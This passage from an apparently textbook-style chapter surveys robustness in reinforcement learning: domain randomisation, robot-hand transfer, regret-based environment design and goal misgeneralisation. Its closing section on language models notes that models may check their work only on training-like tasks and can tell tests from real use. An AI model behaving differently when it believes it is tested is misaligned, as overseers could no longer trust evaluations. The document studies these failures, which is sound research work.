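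The alternative, Arbi-Q, adds a learner that chooses which of the other learners controls the next move. This learner trains on a reward for the agent's overall success, so the scales of the other learners' rewards do not affect it, and Arbi-Q's score did not fall when the wolf reward grew tenfold. However, someone has to write the overall reward, which fixes the tradeoff between food and safety. If that tradeoff changes, the added learner has to train again.

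Separate learners can still let a minor goal outweigh an important one, because their values are added in a weighted sum. The lexicographic DQN of Skalse and colleagues also learns separate values for each goal, but it ranks the goals by priority. A designer could use it to keep the warehouse robot's collision avoidance out of the sum while letting the weights of the lower-priority goals vary with need.

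## Randomised simulators and policies with memory

Abels and colleagues could give their network the current prices of ore and fuel. A robot rarely has such exact information about floor friction or motor wear, and a simulator's values for these are never quite right. Domain randomisation addresses this by training the policy in many slightly different simulators. Whether the policy adjusts to the differences or only tolerates them depends largely on whether it has a memory of recent events.

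### Averaging over floors

The designer lists the simulator's uncertain parameters and chooses a range for each, and the program draws new values from these ranges for each training episode. Training maximises average return over the training contexts, as usual, but the designer chooses those contexts. The policy usually does not observe the values drawn.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses ten stretches of floor per episode. The floor is dry in half of the episodes and icy in the other half. The robot picks its speed at the start of each stretch, when the two floors look the same, and earns these points per stretch:

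| Speed | Dry floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −10 |
| Slow | 6 | 4 |

A policy without memory has to choose one speed for both floors. Going fast averages 0 per stretch and going slowly averages 5, so its best choice is to go slowly everywhere, which earns 50 per episode. A policy with memory can cross the first stretch slowly, record how much the wheels slipped, and then choose the right speed for the other nine. It earns 96 on dry floors and 40 on icy ones, an average of 68. A robot that knew the friction in advance would average 70, so having to measure it first loses only 2 points.

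When a robot trains on a mixture of floors, a policy that checks for slipping gets more reward on average than one that does not, so training favours it without a separate reward for testing the floor. If every training floor were dry, checking would bring no extra reward.

### What one step of memory can do

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example in which a policy without memory fails completely. A system's error $x_t$ changes according to

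$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's correction and $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without corrections, the error grows by 10% per step, and if $a = -1.1$ it also changes sign each time. A controller that reacts only to the current error, $u_t = k x_t$, multiplies the error by $a + k$, which has to lie between −1 and 1 for the error to shrink. If $a = 1.1$, $k$ must be between −2.1 and −0.1. If $a = -1.1$, it must be between 0.1 and 2.1. No value of $k$ works for both systems.

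The controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which reacts to the previous error, stabilises both systems. Starting from an error of 1, preceded by an error of 0, the first system goes through 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75, and the second through −1.1, 1.0, −0.87 and 0.75. Successive errors have the same sign in the first system and opposite signs in the second, so errors two steps apart have the same sign in both, and a correction that opposes the previous error pushes the next one towards zero. The controller's formula is fixed, but the previous error carries enough information about which system is present.

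Fujinami and colleagues also proved that policy gradient training finds the best controller with a given length of memory for a sample of randomised systems. The proof requires a starting controller that stabilises every sampled system at no more than eight times the lowest achievable cost. To find one, they lengthen the memory gradually during training. The systems must also be similar to one another, which probably rules out the example above. They acknowledge that this condition may be stricter than necessary.

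### A robot hand trained in simulation

In an early success for domain randomisation, a robot arm learned to push objects to a target entirely in simulation, with randomised dynamics, and then did about as well on a real table. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI tried a much harder task in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or completed 50 rotations.

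"Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation" used PPO to train a policy that turns a block in a robot hand, in a simulator that drew new physical values for every episode. Masses varied from 50% to 150% of their calibrated values, friction from 70% to 130%, the resistance in the joints from 30% to 300%, and the size of the block from 95% to 105%. The researchers also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, tracking markers that briefly disappear, and small random pushes. The policy did not receive the hand's touch sensor readings, because the researchers could not simulate them accurately.

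To find out which of these additions mattered, they trained five policies and gave each ten attempts on the real hand, alternating between the policies in case the robot changed during the day.

| Training simulator | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
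| No randomisation at all | 0 | 1.1 |

Adding the missing effects mattered as much as randomising the physics. Observation noise seemed to matter less, probably because the motion-capture system tracked the block very accurately. When cameras tracked the block instead, training without observation noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

Even the best of the five policies performed far worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum. Locking one wrist joint raised the real-hand median to 28.5, so the hardware caused part of the difficulty.

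The policy was a recurrent network (an LSTM), which gave it memory. Two versions without memory in the policy, trained with the same randomisation, had medians of only 3.5 and 3 on the real hand, and often got stuck until time ran out. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same score in simulation. This matches the floor example, where memory is useful only if the policy has something to find out.

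Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested whether the recurrent network's internal state contained information about the current simulator. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from this state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although sizes varied by at most 5% either way. The state therefore contained information about block size, though this test alone does not show that the policy used it.

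The real-hand comparison of policies with and without memory used one training run per design and ten attempts each, made at different times on a robot that often needed repair. Still, the gap was wide, with four of the ten attempts with memory producing at least 27 rotations and the best of the 20 without it producing 15. *Isaac Gym* (2021), which describes a simulator that runs on graphics processors, reproduces the task in simulation and also reports better results with recurrent networks.

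Randomisation made training take much longer. Without it, the hand learned to turn the block in simulation after about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours on the team's computers. With full randomisation, reaching the same performance took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of computing.

### Training a memory to replace hidden information

A recurrent policy has to learn from rewards alone what to remember. But the simulator's true friction is known during training, and a designer can use it to teach the policy what to look for. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) applies the usual two-stage method to a four-legged robot.

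1. Train a teacher policy that receives the ordinary observation $o$ and also a short numerical summary $\mu(s)$ of hidden facts about the simulation, such as friction. The teacher chooses the action $a = \pi(o, \mu(s))$.
2. Freeze $\pi$ and train a second network $\eta$, which receives only recent observations $h$, to supply a substitute for the summary. The student then acts by $\hat a = \pi(o, \eta(h))$.

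In the second stage, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the correct responses. The student's mistakes lead it to positions that the teacher would avoid, and it needs to learn what to do there. The design is often called rapid motor adaptation, after a 2021 walking robot that estimated its conditions from its recent movements.

The floor example shows a weakness of the method. A teacher that is given the friction value goes fast on dry floors from the first stretch, so it never learns to test the floor. A student copying it has no information at the start, and if it picks each speed half the time, it averages 65.5 per episode instead of the 68 that a policy can average by testing first. The loss is small here because slipping is noticeable at either speed. It would be larger if the robot had to take extra actions to learn about the floor.

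*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that using the simulator's true parameters as a training signal helps policies transfer to real robots. This holds whether the policy estimates the parameters directly or learns a compact summary of them.

### How the chosen range limits the result

Randomisation prepares a policy only for the variations that its designers thought to include. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot hand could rotate a ball only a few times in a row, and they suspected this was because they had not randomised anything related to rolling. The edge of an object also sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked. Even after further training on simulated prisms, the policy achieved a median of only 5 rotations with an eight-sided prism on the real hand.

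A policy's behaviour depends on how often a condition appears in training, as well as on whether it appears at all. If only one floor in ten is icy, the delivery robot without memory does best by always going fast, which earns an average of 80 per episode, compared with 58 for always going slowly. It then earns −100 on ice, even though its training included icy floors. A policy with memory also starts fast, but it slows down after the first slip and earns 26 on ice. Memory therefore protects against rare conditions better than a compromise does, but only if those conditions occurred often enough in training for the policy to learn how to respond.

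*GzDRL* (2026) tested randomisation over a narrow range on a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. Every ten training episodes, the program changed the mass, the inertia and the response times of the motors by up to 10%. The randomised policy had a lower average reward during training than one trained on fixed values (398 against 428), but a higher one in 1,000 test episodes with randomised values (643 against 440). Results varied a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of 232 and 176. The test apparently used the same 10% range as training, so it gives little evidence of how the policy would handle a drone that is 30% too heavy.

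Widening every range also has risks. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped policies transfer to a real robot, but excessive randomisation hindered transfer. A policy trained on conditions it will never meet may perform worse in those it will. The two systems of Fujinami and colleagues show that a mixture can be so wide that no policy without memory performs acceptably across all of it.

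Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), sets the randomisation ranges according to the policy's performance. Training starts with a single simulator, set to values measured on the real robot, and then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to one end of its current range. Draw all the others from their ranges as usual.
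2. Run the policy, and record how many goals it achieves.
3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 times its calibrated value. If the policy does well at 1.1, the upper end might move to 1.12, while the lower end stays at 0.9 until the policy does well there too. The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle them.

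The OpenAI team hypothesised that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each simulator if there are enough different ones, and that a network with memory therefore has to learn how to adapt. Over several months, training the Rubik's cube policy used 64 graphics processors, 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The 13,000 years include the period in which the team was still changing the simulator and the algorithm.

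Automatic randomisation still widens the ranges of only those parameters that people have listed, so it would not have covered the missing rolling friction. To account for unlisted effects, the team also disturbed the simulation with networks whose weights were random. This method is similar to the trained adversary in RARL but takes less computation.

### Training levels and network size

Video games with generated levels make it easier to measure how much variety is enough in training. The CoinRun experiments of 2018 trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones. Scores on new levels rose with the number of training levels, but even agents trained on 16,000 levels did better on those levels than on new ones. The Procgen suite extended the test to 16 games, and in some of them agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar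 ones. Earlier maze experiments by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

Larger networks helped in both sets of game experiments. In CoinRun, a deeper convolutional network generalised better than the older standard one. In Procgen, networks with two or four times as many channels per layer needed less experience to learn and did better on new levels.

That seems to conflict with the hypothesis that limited capacity forces a network to generalise, since a larger network can memorise more. But even the smaller networks may have been able to memorise a few hundred levels, so that the extra capacity mainly made it easier to learn the skills that all levels share. In practice, the OpenAI team also doubled the size of its recurrent network for the Rubik's cube. Extra levels and capacity cannot, however, correct a policy's reliance on a cue that every training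 level shares, such as the coin always lying at the far end in CoinRun.

The largest networks in robotics are now vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They are first trained generally on images, text and large collections of robot demonstrations. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, adapted two of them, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, to four tasks on a real robot arm. The models' size and general training did not make up for the lack of varied practice on the task. After imitating 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task, OpenVLA succeeded in only 9.1% of attempts on average and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 26.7%.

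### Practising in simulation, anchored by real data

Shi and colleagues used simulation to supply that practice. Their method, RL-Co, first trains the model to imitate a mixture of the real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. It then continues with reinforcement learning in the simulator, while still penalising departures from the real demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\text{real data}).$$

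The second term keeps the model's responses to real camera images from drifting while it trains on simulated ones. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the real arm.

| Model and training | Pick and place | Push cube | Open drawer | Close drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, real demonstrations | 6.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| OpenVLA, real and simulated demonstrations | 23.4 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 40.0 |
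| OpenVLA, RL-Co | 57.8 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 64.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real demonstrations | 71.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 95.0 | 45.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RL-Co | 81.3 | 18.3 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 66.1 |

RL-Co had the highest success rate on every task with both models. Each rate comes from one trained model and 20 to 64 attempts, so the small differences could be due to chance, and a second training run might give different results.

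To check whether reinforcement learning helped only by supplying better examples to imitate, the researchers had $\pi_{0.5}$ imitate simulated experience collected from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. On the drawer-opening task, this raised its success rate from 10% to 20%, while RL-Co reached 65%. On picking and placing, a similar comparison gave 75% for imitation and 81.3% for RL-Co, a difference too small to show which is better. Letting the model practise and experience the results of its own actions therefore seems to help most on harder tasks.

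The researchers also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on picking and placing kinds of objects that were missing from the real demonstrations, and on starting with the arm up to 5 centimetres and 30 degrees away from its usual pose. RL-Co had the highest success rate and the smallest drop in both tests, while the model trained only on real demonstrations got much worse. The simulator had its own set of 25 objects, so the new objects may have been less unfamiliar to RL-Co.

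With visual randomisation alone, a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained in simulation with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds succeeded in only 10.9% of attempts when transferred directly to the real arm. This is weak evidence against domain randomisation in general, because the test varied only appearance. The simulator also left out soft objects and did not reproduce the variations in real friction, so RL-Co's gains probably do not come from preparation for different physics.

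RL-Co still depended on real demonstrations. When neither stage used them, success on picking and placing fell to 6.3%. But for opening drawers, RL-Co with 20 real demonstrations gave better results than training on 200 without simulation. Collecting 200 demonstrations took about two working days. Building the simulator took one day for all four tasks, and generating data and training for drawer opening took about 11 hours of unattended computing.

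### When a fixed rule does as well

Many control problems already have a simple rule that works, so training on varied conditions is worthwhile only if it improves enough on that rule. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies software that decides how many copies of an online service to run. Too few copies make the service slow or cause errors, which counts as a violation, and too many waste money.

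The rule in their comparison comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. It aims to keep processors 70% busy:

$$\text{new copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{processor use}}{70\%} \right\rceil.$$

If three copies are running at 90%, the formula gives 3.86, which rounds up to four. The researchers trained six reinforcement learning algorithms in simulation, five times each, on traffic that wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests per minute, then tested the resulting policies on five other traffic patterns without further training. The table shows average violations for the rule and two of the algorithms.

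| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular cycles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden surge | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues interpret PPO's 13.7 and 19.1 violations as a failure to generalise to sudden surges. However, PPO already had 12.6 violations on its training traffic, and the five runs differed widely, so much of the problem may predate the shift. Neither PPO nor the rule had any violations on the three gentler patterns.

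They also conclude that reinforcement learning helps with both bursts and surges, but their figures support this only for bursts. On bursts, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost. On the sudden surge, all six algorithms averaged more violations than the rule. On all six patterns, the rule was also cheaper than every trained agent except those that saved money by letting the service fail. The absolute violation counts are hard to interpret, because the paper defines a violation as a decision step that misses the target, yet some counts exceed the 240 decisions in a test.

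The surge went from 80 to 240 requests per minute and back. Every traffic level in it lay within the training range, but training had included no jump that abrupt. So when the speed of change matters, the range of values alone doesn't fully describe the variety in a training set.

The design also limited how well the agents could respond. They trained for 50,000 steps, less than nine days of simulated traffic, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might narrow the gaps between algorithms. The agents also had no memory and observed only the current readings, so they could not directly tell whether traffic was rising or falling.

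## Choosing training environments so that the intended goal is learned

In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far end of the level, so an agent earns the same return by running to the end as by seeking the coin, however many levels it practises on. If the coin is later placed elsewhere, an agent that learned to run to the end still jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters, but it runs past the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, and it can do more harm than incompetence because the agent pursues the wrong goal skilfully. The remedy is to train on levels where the two goals require different behaviour, but a person or program has to find those levels.

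### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, each with a coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When tested with the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

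The share of coins collected can hide this fault, because an agent that runs right often touches the coin by accident. In a rerun reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept moving right, past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger percentages reduced the misses further. They plot these rates but don't tabulate them.

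The training levels don't have to cover every position the coin could take. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere instead of heading for the wall. A maze task in which a mouse looks for cheese needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at random within a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large.

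The same study found two other kinds of wrong goal. In one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. In the other game, the agent collected keys but earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had the reverse. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display.

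An agent can score poorly in a test because it has the wrong goal or because it is lost. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent follows an arbitrary rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They classify a low reward together with a path that looks goal-directed as goal misgeneralisation. They tested this on paths they generated themselves on a 20 by 20 grid. Paths to the goal's old position were millions of times more probable under the assumption of a goal, while paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route were more probable under an arbitrary rule. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agents.

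### Average return and worst regret

Standard training can teach a policy the wrong goal even when some levels would expose the mistake. Suppose the coin lies at the end in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the other 1%, and the best achievable return on every level is 1. A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable return there minus the return the policy gets.

| Policy | Score, coin at the end | Score, coin elsewhere | Average score | Worst regret |
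|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Seek the coin | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The policy that runs to the end has a higher average return than the policy that seeks the coin (0.99 against 0.98), but its worst regret is 1 rather than 0.02. Training on average return therefore favours running to the end, while training to minimise the worst regret favours seeking the coin. A policy that scored 1 everywhere would be best by both measures, but training usually stops a little short of the best, and the two objectives then favour different imperfect policies.

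In this example, average training would favour seeking the coin if the coin lay elsewhere in more than 2% of levels. This matches the 2% in the CoinRun experiment only by coincidence, because the break-even share depends on how much less skilled the coin-seeking policy is.

Minimising the worst regret also differs from maximising the worst-case return. If walls cut off the coin on one level, no policy can score there, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Maximising worst-case return therefore does not favour seeking the coin over running to the end. Every policy has a regret of 0 on the blocked level, so that level does not affect which policy has the lowest worst regret.

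### A teacher that looks for regret

To minimise the worst regret, training has to find the levels on which regret is high. In unsupervised environment design, the designer lists the features of a level that can vary, and a program, often called the teacher, chooses their values during training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced regret as the teacher's target in a method called PAIRED. It trains three networks: the policy the designer wants (the protagonist), a second policy for comparison (the antagonist), and the teacher.

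1. The teacher builds a level. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the antagonist and the teacher to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.
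5. The loop starts again with a new level.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.6 and 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In an impossible maze, both players get 0, so the teacher gets no reward. If the players get more reward for finishing sooner, the teacher's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore become harder as the protagonist improves.

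Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the teacher together do as well as they can against the protagonist. As with RARL, training may never reach such an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues also proved that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that successes and failures earn clearly different rewards.

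In zero-shot tests on hand-designed mazes, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts. Agents trained against a teacher that minimised their return solved it in 10%, and agents trained by domain randomisation never did. On another hard maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, in the same order. Each rate comes from five training runs with ten attempts each. These tests measured how well the agents navigated, not which of two goals they pursued.

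The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If the antagonist has also learned to run to the end of the level, both policies miss a moved coin and the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. This could easily happen, since both policies learn from the same levels with the same kind of network.

### Replaying hard levels

Other methods do without a trained teacher and keep a store of useful levels instead. The original version, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed for Procgen, replays levels whose outcomes differ most from the agent's predictions. Combined with the previous leading method, it raised returns on unseen levels by more than 76% over standard baselines. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a later version, robust prioritised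 level replay, which uses an estimate of regret:

1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. For a new level, run the policy without training on the result and estimate its regret. If the estimate is high enough, store the level in place of the one with the lowest estimate.
3. For a replay, draw a stored level, favouring high regret and, to a lesser extent, estimates that are out of date. Train the policy on it and update the estimate.

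This version trains only on levels that have already shown high regret, but it can replay only levels that the random generator has produced. The ACCEL method also makes small random edits, such as adding a wall, to the levels it has just replayed, and stores the edited levels that have high regret.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

Computing exact regret requires the optimal policy for each level, which makes it intractable in complex settings (*No Regrets*, 2024). Replay methods therefore estimate it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the two most common estimates. Both use the critic, a second network that PPO trains along with the policy to predict the policy's future return.

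Positive value loss averages the moments in a run when things went better than the critic predicted. It ignores moments when they went worse. The other estimate, MaxMC, replaces the outcome of the current run with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. If the agent once scored 0.9 on a level and the critic now predicts 0.4 throughout, the estimate is 0.5. If the agent has never scored there, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the level looks worthless for training, however high its true regret is.

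The CoinRun critic shows how both estimates could miss the levels that matter. Langosco and colleagues found that it predicted the highest returns at the end wall, and that showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. When they made the wall passable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals. Suppose the coin has moved, the agent once touched it by accident, and the critic predicts 0.95 out of 1 because the agent is near the wall. MaxMC then gives 0.05, although the agent now misses the coin and its true regret is 1. Positive value loss would also be low, because the agent's return is below the critic's prediction.

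*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that both common estimates of regret performed poorly when a teacher optimised them directly. It derives a lower bound on regret for levels without randomness. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a level, but the agent later reaches a state where it predicts 0.8. An optimal policy could repeat the same moves, so the regret is at least 0.5 if the predictions are correct and there is no reward or discounting in between. The bound can fail when the critic is too optimistic. *PACE* (2026) instead values a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, as a sign of learning. This avoids the critic's errors, but it does not measure regret, so guarantees about minimising the worst regret do not directly carry over.

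### The minimax-regret theorem

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied when training on each objective can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the end, can do badly on the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share in deployment. Let $C$ be a loss that some proxy-optimal policy exceeds on every distinguishing level, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far training may stop short of the best value of its objective.

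For average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they proved that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ in use. Such a policy loses at most 1 on a share $\alpha$ of levels and is optimal on the rest, so its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, training may accept a policy that runs to the end. The theorem shows only that training can produce this policy; whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

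For minimax regret, they proved that every policy $\pi$ within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst regret satisfies

$$V(\pi; \text{use}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \text{use}) - \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the average return on the levels that turn up in use, whatever their mixture. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any average of levels. If half the levels in use had the coin elsewhere, the coin-seeking policy would still score 0.98, while running to the end would score 0.5. The converse is also true, because a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mixture must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

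An imperfect teacher weakens the guarantee only gradually. If the teacher's levels always come within 0.05 of the highest regret, the policy's possible loss grows by 0.05. The estimates described above do not guarantee any such bound.

### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the objectives on three small maze games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. After training, they scored each policy on 256 distinguishing levels.

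| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

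Below these shares, policies trained by domain randomisation showed the pattern of goal misgeneralisation, doing well on ordinary levels and doing well at the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares.

The researchers compared robust prioritised level replay with ACCEL, and combined each with two estimates of regret. The first subtracts the policy's current average return from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, and avoids the critic's errors because it uses actual returns. The second subtracts the current average return from the true maximum, which the researchers computed by solving every maze. With the second estimate, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At a share of 1 in 100,000,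 the published training settings imply about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million random ones in each of the two cheese games. ACCEL could work with so few because its edits made many similar copies of them.

Regret-based training took about twice as long because it also has to run the policy on levels that it doesn't train on. But longer training did not fully close the gap for domain randomisation. In Cheese on a Dish, policies trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, they still did worse than policies trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

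The input grid in that game made the wrong goal unusually attractive. The dish's position filled six of the grid's nine layers, while the cheese's filled one. When the dish also had only one layer, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even at small shares. Adding layers for the dish made domain randomisation much more vulnerable but barely affected the regret-based methods. So the network's input also influences which goal an agent learns, and training on high-regret levels can compensate for an input that favours the wrong one.

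The researchers also tested teachers that look for low return instead of high regret. These teachers filled most of their stores with mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, such mazes typically made up around 80% of the store, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents rarely received reward to learn from and failed even on ordinary levels.

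### Where minimising regret failed

In Keys and Chests, domain randomisation beat ACCEL when ACCEL had to estimate the best return from past runs. An agent rarely opens all three chests by chance, because chests are much scarcer on these levels than on ordinary ones. If it has never opened more than one and still opens one on average, its estimated regret is 0, even though it could have opened two more. ACCEL's edits then spread the levels with misleading estimates, which probably explains why it did worse here than plain replay. The method's best results in this game depend on the true maximum, which the researchers could compute only because the mazes were small. For each level, they checked 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests.

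Every method that could not create distinguishing levels failed when the share of these levels fell below some threshold, except ACCEL with the true maximum, which failed only when the share was zero. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze, several policies that did well on average still missed it in particular places. Training may not have found the policy that the theorem describes.

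At a share of zero, the result depends on which levels the program can generate. ACCEL still learned the right goal when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, but not when they could change only the walls and the starting position. Someone therefore has to include the cheese's position among the features that can vary, because regret cannot resolve an ambiguity that exists on every available level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a more general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

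The reward also has to be correct on the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who never imagined cheese outside the corner may have written a reward for reaching the corner. A policy that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese would then have no regret in training.

Finally, the guarantee weakens when the policy cannot see the whole level. Suppose that on some levels the coin is behind one of two closed doors and the agent may open only one. No policy can guarantee a regret below 0.5 on these levels. A policy that misses visible coins half the time on all the other levels therefore has the same worst-case regret as one that never misses them, so the objective does not favor the better policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a lexicographic refinement that reduces regret on the remaining levels once the worst-case regret cannot fall further.

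### Language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models that have already learned from text. They typically train on a selected set of tasks and expect the gains to carry over to users' much more varied requests. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the goals that language models learn under average-return training and regret-based training. The closest work is a method for deliberately producing such failures.

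*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies, which may act differently on different kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning should shift weight towards the policies that earn more reward on the training prompts. Suppose one policy checks its work on every task, and another checks it only on tasks like those in training. Both earn the same in training, as do seeking the coin and running to the end, so reinforcement learning should not favour either. If the policy that always checks earns slightly less, perhaps because it sometimes runs out of time, training will favour the other one.

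Language models may also be able to tell generated training tasks from real requests. The paper cites extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use, and it expects more capable models to do so more readily. In the mazes, levels with the cheese outside the corner were of the same kind in training and testing, whereas a teacher for language models would have to generate tasks that resemble real requests closely enough for good behaviour to carry over. It would also need an estimate of the best possible answer to each task.

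## What explaining a finished policy can and cannot do for robustness

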